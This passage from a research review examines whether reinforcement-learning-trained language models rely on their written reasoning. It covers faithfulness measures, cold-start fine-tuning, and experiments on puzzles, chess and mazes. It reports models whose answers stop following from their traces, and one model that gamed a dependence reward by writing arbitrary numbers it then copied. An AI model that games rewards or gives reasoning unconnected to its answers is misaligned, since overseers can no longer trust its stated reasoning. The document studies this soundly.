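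The proof also assumes that the imitated traces are good. Every long example is correct, and the model computes each running parity from the one before. These traces are already load-bearing when RL begins, so RL only makes the model write them more often. Tsilivis and colleagues leave noisy traces, the kind a weak model gets from a strong teacher, to future work.

### Learning to backtrack

Even a perfect trace can be a poor example to imitate if it omits the mistakes that the student will make. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) shows this with a maze. From a fork, $W$ branches lead to $W$ possible targets. Each branch is a line of $K$ segments, and within each segment $L$ parallel edges connect the same two points. The model picks its next move based only on its last move. It doesn't know which branch holds the target, so it has to try branches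 and back out of the wrong ones.

SFT on shortest paths teaches the model to keep going forwards. The examples contain no backward moves, so the loss has no gradient for what to do after one, and the model keeps its pretrained behaviour there. On the way out of a dead end it tends to turn round again, because at one end of every segment $L$ parallel edges lead the wrong way. RL trains the model on its own failed walks. Wei and Kim prove that with a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for length, the model learns to go straight to the end of a branch and straight back. The expected search time is then proportional to $WK$, compared with $WL^K$ after SFT. In their simulation, with $W = K = 15$ and $L = 5$, the RL-trained model needs about 900 moves, while the factor $L^K$ in the SFT search time is roughly 30 billion.

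The proof's assumptions make learning easier than it would be in practice. Wei and Kim let each parameter move at a constant speed in the direction of the exact gradient, so a gradient of 0.0006 moves a parameter as fast as one of 0.096. This removes the slowdown that gives the no-exploration regime its name. The length penalty also makes the reward depend directly on the trace, though they expect a simple cap on length to have the same effect.

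Another theorem covers fine-tuning the pretrained model on walks generated by the RL-trained one, including dead ends. The student's search time is again proportional to $WK$. So imitation is enough here without RL on the student, provided the traces show what to do after a wrong turn.

This result depends on two features of the maze setup. First, the path is the answer, so the trace can't be decorative. Second, the student is the same kind of model as the teacher and chooses each move from the previous one, so it can carry out every step it imitates. A small model that copies a much larger one may not be able to carry out every step, and it can usually write an answer that doesn't follow from its trace.

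## Training runs with and without a cold start

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a cold start does to a trace, in a paper released in April 2026 and published at ICML the same year. They trained small models by RL on one kind of puzzle at a time. Some models went straight into RL, and others first imitated traces from a much stronger model. The proofs don't cover the second case, in which a weak student copies a strong teacher on tasks it can often answer without carrying out any steps.

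### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Their measure of dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), repeats the truncation test at every token. Take a question $q$, a trace $t_1, \ldots, t_T$ and the answer $y$ that the model gave after it. Let $p_k$ be the probability of $y$ when the model has to answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole trace. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

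Bernoulli($p$) is a biased coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Heads means that the model answers $y$, and tails covers every other answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin, then

$$\text{JS} = H\!\left(\frac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2}.$$

If a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 at every cut, $p_k$ equals $p_T$ throughout, so every term is zero and CIR is 0. If the probability instead stays at 0.1 for the first nine tenths of the trace and jumps to 0.9 in the last tenth, each early cut compares a coin with probability 0.1 to one with probability 0.9. In natural logarithms, each coin has an entropy of 0.325 and the fair coin halfway between them has 0.693, so each early cut contributes 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The cuts in the last tenth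 contribute nothing, so CIR is 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.33.

The same trace scores 0.48 with base-2 logarithms. Yu and colleagues don't state which base they used, and the maximum possible score depends on it.

| Probability of the final answer as the trace unfolds | CIR, natural logarithm | CIR, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, then 0.9 from halfway | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.1, then 0.9 in the last tenth | 0.33 | 0.48 |
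| 0, then 1 at the very end (the maximum) | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.01, then 0.05 in the last tenth | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A reported CIR of 0.4 is therefore 58% of the maximum with natural logarithms and 40% with base 2. The choice of base doesn't affect comparisons between runs, because changing it multiplies every score by the same factor.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the measure. That trace makes the answer five times as likely, but it scores close to zero because the answer's probability remains low. Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near zero as a sign that the model's answer was fixed before it began to write. When a puzzle's answer is a whole grid of numbers, a low score could also mean that the model spreads its probability over many grids. High accuracy would rule out that explanation, but the tasks with the lowest CIR don't all have high accuracy.

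### Sufficiency of Reasoning

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is the test in which a second language model reads the trace. The experimenters first delete every exact match of the answer from the trace. SR is 1 if the reader gives the same reply with and without the question, and 0 otherwise.

The reader is OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which is instructed to follow the trace without adding any knowledge and to reply "no answer found" if the trace doesn't lead to an answer. Taken literally, this rule counts two such replies as agreement, but the near-zero scores on vague traces suggest that Yu and colleagues handled these pairs differently. When they repeated the measurement with gpt-4.1-mini, the changes in SR over training correlated at 0.97 with the original ones.

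A trace can score well on this test just by restating the question, since the reader then has the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore added a stricter variant, SR−, which also deletes paraphrases of the question. They use it mainly to check the models they trained to score well on SR.

### Forty tasks without a cold start

The tasks come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle types, each with rules that score an answer between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues chose 40 on which Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, succeeded some of the time, and they favored tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no tasks. They trained on each task separately, using GRPO with 20,000 examples, eight outputs per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The model had no fine-tuning on think-tag traces, but it was the instruction-tuned version, which could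 already write explanations on request.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. We would expect roughly the same counts if training moved each score up or down at random, so they support neither repair nor entrenchment as a general rule. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1.

The starting value partly predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits the argument that an outcome reward can only strengthen a dependence that is already there. It also fits a simpler explanation, that some tasks need a trace and others don't, both before and after training.

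The traces changed in different ways. On a geometry task, the model began writing out slopes, line equations and an intersection point, and both measures rose. On a task that applies a series of operations to a matrix, accuracy improved while the trace shrank to a plan that named the operations without showing any intermediate matrices. On futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, the trace from Meta's Llama 3.2-3B shrank even further. By the end of training it read only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt's formatting instructions.

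This collapse needs an explanation, because an outcome reward doesn't systematically favour any particular kind of trace if the trace has no effect on the answer. The early traces may have influenced the answers and made them worse. A small model that writes out matrix operations will get some of them wrong, and if it then reads its answer off a wrong matrix, it loses a reward that it might have earned by answering directly. RL would then suppress detailed traces until those that remained were too vague to affect the answers. Yu and colleagues don't test this, but they did rule out one technical cause on five tasks. When they switched to DrGRPO, a variant that drops two of GRPO's normalising steps, the traces were nearly the same.

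### The same tasks with no trace at all

Yu and colleagues then trained a second set of models to answer directly. They used the same settings but put the opening answer tag immediately after the question in the prompt, which left no room for reasoning.

On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning model's final accuracy was on average 0.053 lower than the direct-answer model's, so writing a trace did not improve accuracy. On tasks where at least one of the two measures ended high, the reasoning model's accuracy was on average 0.18 higher.

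This comparison doesn't involve truncation, so it avoids the weaknesses of CIR, but it separates the tasks in much the same way. It is the paper's best evidence that the low scores are real. Like any comparison with direct answering, it can't show that a particular reasoning model ignored its trace. The group with the 0.18 lead also mixes high-CIR tasks with tasks where the trace is only readable, so we can't tell how large the lead would be for the high-CIR tasks alone.

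Gains in accuracy correlated only weakly with gains in CIR (rank correlation 0.17, not statistically significant) and more strongly with gains in SR (0.57). Both measures reliably increased on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Of the tasks below that threshold, 63% lost both SR and CIR or, as Yu and colleagues describe the plot, fell in the quadrant where SR declines.

Part of the exception may be an artefact rather than evidence for repair on tasks that the model can't solve by a shortcut. A gain of 50 points requires a low starting accuracy, and a model that is unsure of its answers has a low CIR whether or not it uses its trace. As the model becomes more confident, $p_T$ rises, so CIR can rise too.

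### Mathematics and other models

Level 5 of MATH, the hardest part of a standard set of competition problems, gave a much better result. With the same training and no cold start, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. The 45-point gain in accuracy shows that 50 points isn't a sharp boundary. More importantly, laboratories use RLVR most in mathematics, and an outcome reward can evidently increase dependence on the reasoning there without a separate cold start. This may be because the instruction-tuned model had already seen enough worked solutions for its earlier training to act as a cold start.

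Yu and colleagues print an example from this run which shows that the two measures do not test whether the reasoning is correct. The problem asks for the area between $y = |x|$ and $y = -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. Before RL, the trace only describes the two lines. After RL, it works through intersection points, wrongly arrives at a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and still gets 4.5. This trace could do well on both measures, because a reader could recover 4.5 from it and the model may have got 4.5 from the final multiplication. Alternatively, the model may already have had 4.5 and found dimensions to match.

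Results for other models were mixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, and Llama 3.2-3B also scored low. With Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally improved over training, while CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. A larger model may give better explanations while relying less on them. But the experimenters had chosen tasks to suit the 3B model's abilities, and the 7B model was already good at many of them. Results at these sizes are weak evidence about a model like R1, which is about a hundred times as large as the biggest model tested.

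The outcome can be unstable, as in the geometry task. An appendix describes a run in which the trace changed from an explanation that a triangle's altitudes meet at its orthocentre to a bare instruction to use the formula, and both measures fell. The appendix attributes this run to the 3B model, but the main text lists the same task among that model's clearest improvements, so the run probably came from another model.

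### Eight tasks with a cold start

For the cold-start runs, Yu and colleagues chose eight of the tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. Three involve matrices, two involve binary numbers, and the others are futoshiki, a small sudoku and tsumego (Go problems). The researchers fine-tuned the base model on 0, 2, 8, 64 or 512 example traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, then ran the usual RL.

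The fine-tuning loss covered only the text between the think tags, not the answer after them. In the notation of the gradient split, this trains $p(t \mid q)$, how the model writes traces, and affects $p(a \mid q, t)$, how it answers, only through shared weights. Ordinary SFT also gives the model practice at answering directly, so this cold start does less to teach the model to bypass the trace. The training text still included some answers, because a worked solution normally ends by stating its result.

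| Example traces | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at about 0.3 without a cold start, while runs with more examples kept improving and finished at roughly 0.5 to 0.63.

The eight tasks were chosen for their extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when measured again. That tendency can't explain the table, because scores in the run with no examples stayed low on the same tasks. A bigger worry is that Yu and colleagues report additional random seeds for only one of their later experiments, so small differences between rows, such as 0.65 against 0.75, may not mean much.

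### Which stage made the difference

Before any training, the model had a CIR of about 0.1 and an SR of about 0.2 on these tasks. RL alone roughly halved both. With 64 examples, the cold start and RL together added about 0.3 to CIR and 0.45 to SR.

Yu and colleagues plot both measures from the start of RL and report that they rose during RL when the model had a cold start. With 2 or 8 examples, they describe a modest rise in CIR and say that RL preserved SR and then gradually increased it. In the 1.5B model, supervised training on 8 or 64 examples improved both measures, and RL largely kept or extended these gains. The supervised stage therefore produced part of the increase and RL produced the rest. Their text gives starting values only for the run with no examples, so it doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

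The same reward on the same eight tasks lowered CIR in a model that began with vague traces and raised it in one that began with worked steps. This difference in direction matters more than the proportions, and it is what the selection argument predicts. Even two examples seem to have been enough to start the process. Two worked solutions can teach a model to write down intermediate results, though they can hardly teach it to solve Go problems.

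It is less clear that RL repaired anything. If fine-tuning alone had already raised CIR well above 0.1, RL only strengthened a dependence that the cold start had created. That would still be good news for the usual training recipe, but the outcome would depend mainly on the quality of the cold start.

The accuracy figures suggest that the new traces helped the models answer correctly. On tasks with low CIR and SR, direct-answer models had scored about five points higher on average than the reasoning models. If that gap holds for these eight tasks, direct answering would reach an accuracy of about 0.35, more than 25 points below the best cold-started models. Training direct-answer models on the same eight tasks would give a cleaner comparison. It is also unclear how much the models learned about the tasks from o3-mini, such as what "mirror along the counterdiagonal" means. That knowledge could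 improve answers with or without a trace.

The teacher's traces were unusually good training material. o3-mini's instructions were to write clear intermediate steps, as if another student had to learn the task from its solution, and to make sure that a verifier could reach the same answer. The verifier instruction nearly describes SR, so the high SR scores partly reflect the prompt. Short steps also suit a weak student. A 3B model that can't transform a matrix five times in one step can probably reverse a row, write it down and continue. Traces that a large reasoning model writes for itself, with skipped steps, dead ends and revisions, might not have the same effect.

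### What a rise in CIR can hide

CIR measures when the answer becomes likely as the trace is revealed, so it can't distinguish a model that uses its reasoning steps from one that only waits until the end of the trace to answer. Suppose a model works out a rotated matrix while it reads the question, but fine-tuning has taught it to answer only after a line such as "the resulting matrix is". If an experimenter cuts the trace after the second step and asks for an answer, the model may copy the half-finished matrix it has just written. The right answer then becomes likely only at the end, and CIR is high even though the model never needed the steps.

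The same problem arises if the trace is filler until its last line, where the model states the result it then copies into the answer. The answer depends on that line alone, and because the jump comes late, CIR is close to its maximum. SR partly guards against this, because the experimenters delete the answer before the reader sees the trace.

Trace length also makes the result harder to interpret. In the 1.5B model, longer traces had higher CIR, with a correlation of 0.7. Longer traces often contain more steps, but they also allow more computation before the answer. Counterfactual insertion or filler of equal length could separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the extra computation, but Yu and colleagues report neither test for the cold-started models. The gain in accuracy makes it unlikely that the model already had the answer and only delayed giving it, since delay alone would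 not improve accuracy. The extra computation remains a possible explanation.

### Paying the model to use its trace

Yu and colleagues also tried to raise the two measures without any teacher, by adding one of them to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computation, the researchers estimated CIR from ten cuts per trace. Reward weights of 1.0 worked best. Each reward raised its own measure and generally the other one too, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. SR− also rose, so the models had not simply learned to repeat the question. In three more runs with new seeds and a CIR weight of 0.8, the models learned more slowly at first but again finished at about the same accuracy as the baseline.

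Yu and colleagues had suggested that scores were low because the necessary traces might lie too far from what the model could reliably write. The effect of such a reward rules out this explanation. On at least some tasks, the same model began to depend on its trace without outside examples once training rewarded it for doing so. The model had the ability, but a reward for correct answers alone gave it no incentive to use it.

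The equal accuracy supports the same conclusion, since an outcome reward can't favour using the trace if that doesn't produce more correct answers. The cold start, by contrast, also raised accuracy. It gave the model a better method, while the CIR reward mostly changed how the model reached answers it could get anyway. On tasks with near-zero initial accuracy, neither extra reward reliably helped.

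A model trained on a measure can also learn to exploit it, and the printed examples suggest that this happened. One task asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model fills two lists with about twenty arbitrary numbers each and answers 557, far more swaps than such a string could need. Nobody could predict 557 from the question, so if the model copies it from the trace, CIR will be high, and the model will be rewarded for this even though the answer is wrong.

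In another trace, a CIR-trained model counts the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It writes a string that contains eight ones, then reports sixteen, when the correct count is seventeen. The final answer may well depend on the reported sixteen, but that number doesn't follow from the string before it, so the dependence reaches back only one line. Yu and colleagues found that both rewards made concrete steps and calculations more common, but they checked only whether such steps were present, not whether they were correct. In the summary for ICML, they write that their two fixes "restore trustworthy reasoning without sacrificing accuracy", but "trustworthy" is too strong, at least for the extra rewards.

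### Other ways to reward or train for use of the trace

Several groups have tried related methods that reward different things. *CRoS* (2026) adds a reward for causal dependence but gives it only when the answer is correct, so a trace like the one that ends in 557 would receive nothing. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, suppress a model's attention to its trace, identify which tokens they must restore to recover the correct answer, and turn this into a reward. On grade-school mathematics, the traces became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, but the researchers have yet to verify that the traces became more faithful, and they worry that the reward may discourage self-correction. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise steps written after the answer is available, and withholds the reward from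 outputs that the probe flags. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, use a verifier to check each step against the documents needed for a question, and give credit for a correct answer mainly to the steps that pass. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while plain GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. This reward improves the content of the trace, but a supported step may still have no effect on the answer.

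Rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning doesn't always make it do so. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to intervene or stay silent, with a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. The gap used to measure this dependence was 0.126 in the original model and 0.080 after training with the bonus, which the paper treats as comparable. Choosing between two options may be so easy to do in one step that a reasoning trace adds little.

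In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. One of their methods stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update, so training can't directly strengthen a link from question to answer. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only positions in the reasoning trace contribute directly to the weight update. Both methods act on the part of the update through which a model learns to bypass its trace.

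Jia and colleagues first tested arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary RL, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google increasingly followed the hint, even when it was wrong. They then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared how far the answer shifted. As training went on, the answer depended more on the prompt relative to the trace. This is a clear case of an outcome reward making a model rely less on its trace when a shortcut is available. With CoT Gradient and the two methods that block links from the prompt to the answer, the answer continued to depend on the trace about as much as on the prompt, or more.

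CoT Gradient, which trains a model to use its trace, matched the accuracy of standard RL on ordinary competition mathematics in a 7B Qwen model. When the experimenters added wrong hints at test time, both versions followed them about equally often, but the CoT Gradient model was more likely to show the hint's influence in its trace.

Jia and colleagues also tested a measure that resembles an extreme form of truncation, in which they hid the whole trace from the answer tokens and recorded how much the answer distribution changed. They compared Qwen3-8B with a distilled 14B version of DeepSeek-R1. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and the DeepSeek model 54.3%. Hiding the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure points in the wrong direction. That follows only if the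 model that discloses more also depends more on its trace, but a model can mention a hint in a trace that its answer doesn't need.

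## Experiments that change what the model is taught to imitate

In Yu and colleagues' runs, a few worked solutions from o3-mini were enough to change what RL did to the traces. A model can copy several things at once from a worked solution: the particular steps that lead to the answer, habits such as checking a result before using it, and the format of writing at length before answering. Other groups have varied these separately and then applied RL. They mostly measured accuracy, or how well the trace fits the answer, so their evidence about whether the answer depends on the trace is less direct than a truncation test would provide.

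### Long traces or finished solutions

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied RL with rewards that carry little information. In one setting, the model trained on only eight problems. In another, the researchers replaced 70% of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In a third, they used no reference answers and rewarded whichever answer most of the model's samples agreed on.

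In these settings, a model can easily earn reward without reasoning by memorising eight answers. Rahman and colleagues measure reward saturation, the first training step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. On eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, took 302 steps to saturate. By then it had gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's training reward also rose almost as fast when most of the labels were wrong, which suggests that it was fitting answers rather than learning methods. The Qwen model had no instruction tuning, so part of its larger gain may have come from learning the answer format.

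Rahman and colleagues tried to slow this memorisation with a cold start. Using 43,500 mathematics problems from a public collection, they trained one version of Llama-3.2-3B on long reasoning traces with correct final answers and another on only the final solutions. They did this with both the base model and a copy already trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then ran RL on these four models and the standard instruction-tuned Llama in each of the three settings.

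| Preparation before RL | Gain with eight problems | Gain with 70% wrong labels | Gain with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | None | None | None |
| Base model, final solutions | None | None | None |
| Base model, traces | Modest | None | Modest |
| Extra pretraining, final solutions | None | Modest | None |
| Extra pretraining, traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

The table shows accuracy on test problems. Accuracy depended on the traces in two settings, and with wrong labels the model also needed the extra pretraining.

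The final solutions probably contained some working, since training on them took about 0.27 billion tokens, or more than 6,000 per problem over the whole run. The experiment therefore doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. Training on the traces took about a billion tokens. Rahman and colleagues treat the two amounts as nearly equal because both are tiny next to the 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining. But without that pretraining, the base model given traces was trained on almost four times as much text as the one given solutions. If the content rather than the amount of text made the difference, the cause was probably the searching and checking that a finished solution leaves out.

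They also report that training on traces improved "reasoning faithfulness". They used a language model to judge whether each trace was consistent with the final answer and contained the information needed to justify it. This measures logical support, which is close to Yu and colleagues' sufficiency, and doesn't show that the answer depended on the trace. The scores clearly separated the models only in mathematics. On science questions, most traces from every model supported their answers. On graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen scored about the same, and Rahman and colleagues could tell them apart only by combining the score with a measure of how varied the supporting traces were.

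The gains on new problems are better evidence that the model's answers depend on its traces, though still indirect. If a model reaches its answers through its traces, it has to write better traces to earn more reward, and these should also help on other problems. We would then expect slow saturation followed by gains on new problems. But a long trace might also slow memorisation just by putting thousands of tokens between the question and the answer.

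### Single moves or lines of play

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) varied a part of the cold start that contains no reasoning. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play chess. At first, only 8% of the model's moves were legal. In the "best move" data, the model sees a board and immediately writes the move that a chess engine prefers. In the "best line" data, it writes the next four to six moves of best play by both sides, followed by the expected change in the engine's evaluation. The two main runs each mixed one of these kinds of data with smaller amounts of other data, including written reasoning from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for a total of 60 million tokens.

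RL then used 16,384 questions that asked the model to reason before a task such as choosing the best of five moves. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness (how well the reasoning matched the chosen move). The last column of the table averages the three ratings. The small runs used 15 million tokens of fine-tuning data and half as many RL questions.

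| Cold-start data | Best of five moves, before and after RL | Reasoning score, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Best moves, large run | 29% → 60% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Best lines, large run | 28% → 57% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best moves, then best lines, large run | 31% → 62% | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Best moves, small run | 29% → 37% | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| Best lines, small run | 25% → 28% | 4.2 → 2.4 |
| Best lines with other data, small run | 29% → 38% | 4.7 → 3.1 |
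| Written-out search, small run | 25% → 35% | 4.4 → 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick's traces, small run | 29% → 34% | 4.4 → 3.9 |

In the large runs, the two kinds of data led to similar accuracy but very different reasoning traces. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report the same difference in the faithfulness rating alone. During RL, the best-move model's answers became inconsistent with its reasoning, while the best-line model's answers mostly stayed consistent. In one output with the lowest faithfulness rating, the best-move model's reasoning covers moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks. The model then opens a second reasoning block, leaves it empty, and plays b2b3, a pawn move that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

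Such a mismatch is stronger evidence about dependence than a match is. The model can't have copied b2b3 from a trace that doesn't contain it, whereas a trace that supports the chosen move may be a rationalisation. The best-move model also kept improving as its reasoning score fell, and its outputs did not get longer, so it was probably learning to choose moves directly. This is consistent with the theory, because a cold start in which the model practises answering without a trace makes the shortcut easier to use. RL seems to have weakened an existing connection between the trace and the move here.

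Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that best lines teach the model how positions develop and what they are worth, which it can then use when it reasons in words. A simpler explanation may be that to write a line of play, the model has to choose each move in view of the moves it has just written, and it needs the same skill to use a trace. But lines do not seem to be enough by themselves. Both small best-line models lost much of their reasoning score during RL, so the amount of data or the longer RL must have mattered too.

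Training on the written-out search produced the most surprising failure. A program built these traces from an engine's real search, with candidate moves, replies, evaluations and rejected branches, so they contained no false statements. The reasoning score still fell to 2.3. In a separate test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 71% of the tokens in such traces became almost perfectly predictable after fine-tuning. These were often stock phrases, while the tokens that stayed uncertain tended to be moves and evaluations. As with the product 23 × 47 in the first section, a model can learn that an evaluation follows a move without being able to evaluate the position. Llama 4 Maverick's traces often contained false claims about the board, yet the model that imitated them kept a score of 3.9.

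Traces can also become more accurate while the answer stops following from them. In the large best-move run, the share of moves in the trace that were legal rose from 48% to 83% during RL, even though the reward did not check the trace. In the best-line run, it rose from 48% to 88%.

The ratings are rough. The faithfulness scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with blind ratings by two of the researchers. Across all the runs, a better reasoning score before RL was associated with better final play, but it didn't predict which model's traces would stop matching its answers, since the two main runs started RL at 5.0 and 4.9.

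### Good habits and wrong answers

Rahman's team used only traces that ended in correct answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that matters. The task was Countdown, a game in which players use the four arithmetic operations to combine given numbers into a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, although both started similarly low. Before PPO, Qwen's traces already contained checking and backtracking, while Llama's contained very little of either.

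They then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had instructed to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. After this "priming", RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level or above. Llama did just as well when every priming example ended in a wrong solution.

Two controls kept the format but removed the habits. One used empty traces, and the other filled each trace with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real ones. With either control, Llama finished at about 30–35%, no better than without priming. Empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had. Being able to write more tokens was therefore not enough for RL to make those tokens useful.

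A wrong solution can still contain sound steps. With the numbers above, a failed solution might include 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43, marked as too high, then 30 − 25 + 3 × 4 = 17, marked as too low, and end with a wrong guess. The arithmetic is correct, and the solution still shows how to use a written result to decide what to try next. The experiment therefore separates the effect of useful habits from the effect of correct final answers, but it doesn't show that a model can learn equally well from nonsense.

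In the model primed with all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking, while subgoals and backward reasoning faded. But each of those two survived when the priming set paired it only with backtracking. So whether a habit survived depended partly on which others were available, as one would expect if RL reinforces each trace relative to the model's alternatives. Late in its training, Qwen also stopped writing verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just wrote out one combination after another until one worked.

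The priming examples came from Countdown itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general source. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, which a larger model had selected for these habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After RL, this Llama performed about as well as Qwen, while a Llama trained on similar text with few of the habits improved little.

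Gandhi and colleagues measured only accuracy and how often each habit appeared. Their controls show that a model needs some useful behaviour before RL can reinforce it, which is the exploration problem from the theory. The controls don't show that the trained model uses its own checks, though this is plausible in Countdown, where trying many combinations in one forward pass is hard.

Pang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tasks in which one procedure fits every case. In their main task, the model decides whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. It has to find both numbers, work out what each one measures, match the names and dates around them, and compare. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning by human annotators and then applied RLVR. Performance barely changed when they used a tenth as many examples, or when they randomly corrupted 25% of the examples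 but kept the overall procedure.

This is a milder test than Gandhi's, because three quarters of the examples remained sound. Pang and colleagues also looked at the words models chose where the reasoning could branch. Models trained with both stages used more task-related terms, while models trained with RL alone tended to use general connectives such as "but" and "because". This is evidence about how the traces are worded, but the models may still take a yes-or-no answer straight from the documents.

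### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) made the imitated steps entirely irrelevant. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the search algorithm A\*, and a correct path. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly explores the most promising one, so a program can check line by line whether a log follows the algorithm's rules.

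To train the "swapped" models, the researchers paired each maze with its own correct path but the log of a different maze. On one family of mazes, which have no loops, the swapped model found a path in 83.3% of tests, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct logs and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. The researchers repeated the experiment on a second family of mazes, with randomly placed walls.

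They then trained all four trace-writing models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes and checked the traces again. The results below are for test mazes from the same family as the training mazes.

| Training mazes | Logs imitated | Correct paths, before and after RL | Valid traces among correct outputs, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
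| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

RL made the swapped models almost perfectly accurate, but none of their traces became valid. There were no valid traces for RL to reinforce, and the models could earn the reward without them. This experiment is clear evidence against repair, if repair means that an outcome reward turns irrelevant steps into sound ones.

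The model that had learned correct logs for the random-wall mazes could write valid traces, but it did so less often during RL. Averaged over five kinds of test maze, correct paths after a valid trace fell from about 39% to about 32% of all outputs, while correct paths after an invalid trace rose from about 6% to about 36%. All of the net gain in accuracy therefore came with traces that broke the rules of A\*. Wen and colleagues conjecture that $\beta$, the chance of a correct answer after an incorrect trace, falls during RL, but here it rose from roughly one in ten to one in two.

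After RL, the model imitated A\* less exactly, but its answers may have depended on the traces just as much. The checker rejects a whole trace for one mistake, such as expanding a square that was never on the list, and traces with this as their first error rose from 18% to 40% of outputs. Such a trace may still contain everything needed to find the path. Malformed traces also became rarer, which would raise $\beta$ even if the model had learned no new shortcut. Among traces that followed the rules all the way to the goal, the final path contradicted the trace in about 14% of cases before RL and 10% after.

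In a further experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs in a smaller set of 50,000 loop-free mazes. With a quarter swapped, RL raised the share of correct outputs with valid traces from 84.9% to 91.9%. With three quarters swapped, it lowered this share from 30.3% to 13.2%, while accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%. The effect of the same reward on validity therefore depended on what the model had imitated. The share could have fallen because RL made swapped traces more common (the trace term) or because the model became better at answering after them (the answer term). The published figures don't separate the two.

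It is unclear why training on irrelevant logs helped so much compared with training on paths alone. The model may use the extra tokens as room for computation, in which case the trace would be useful but its content would not matter. Or the long examples may have made training itself more effective. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens act like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. Deleting or swapping the trained models' traces would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers only tested whether the traces were valid.

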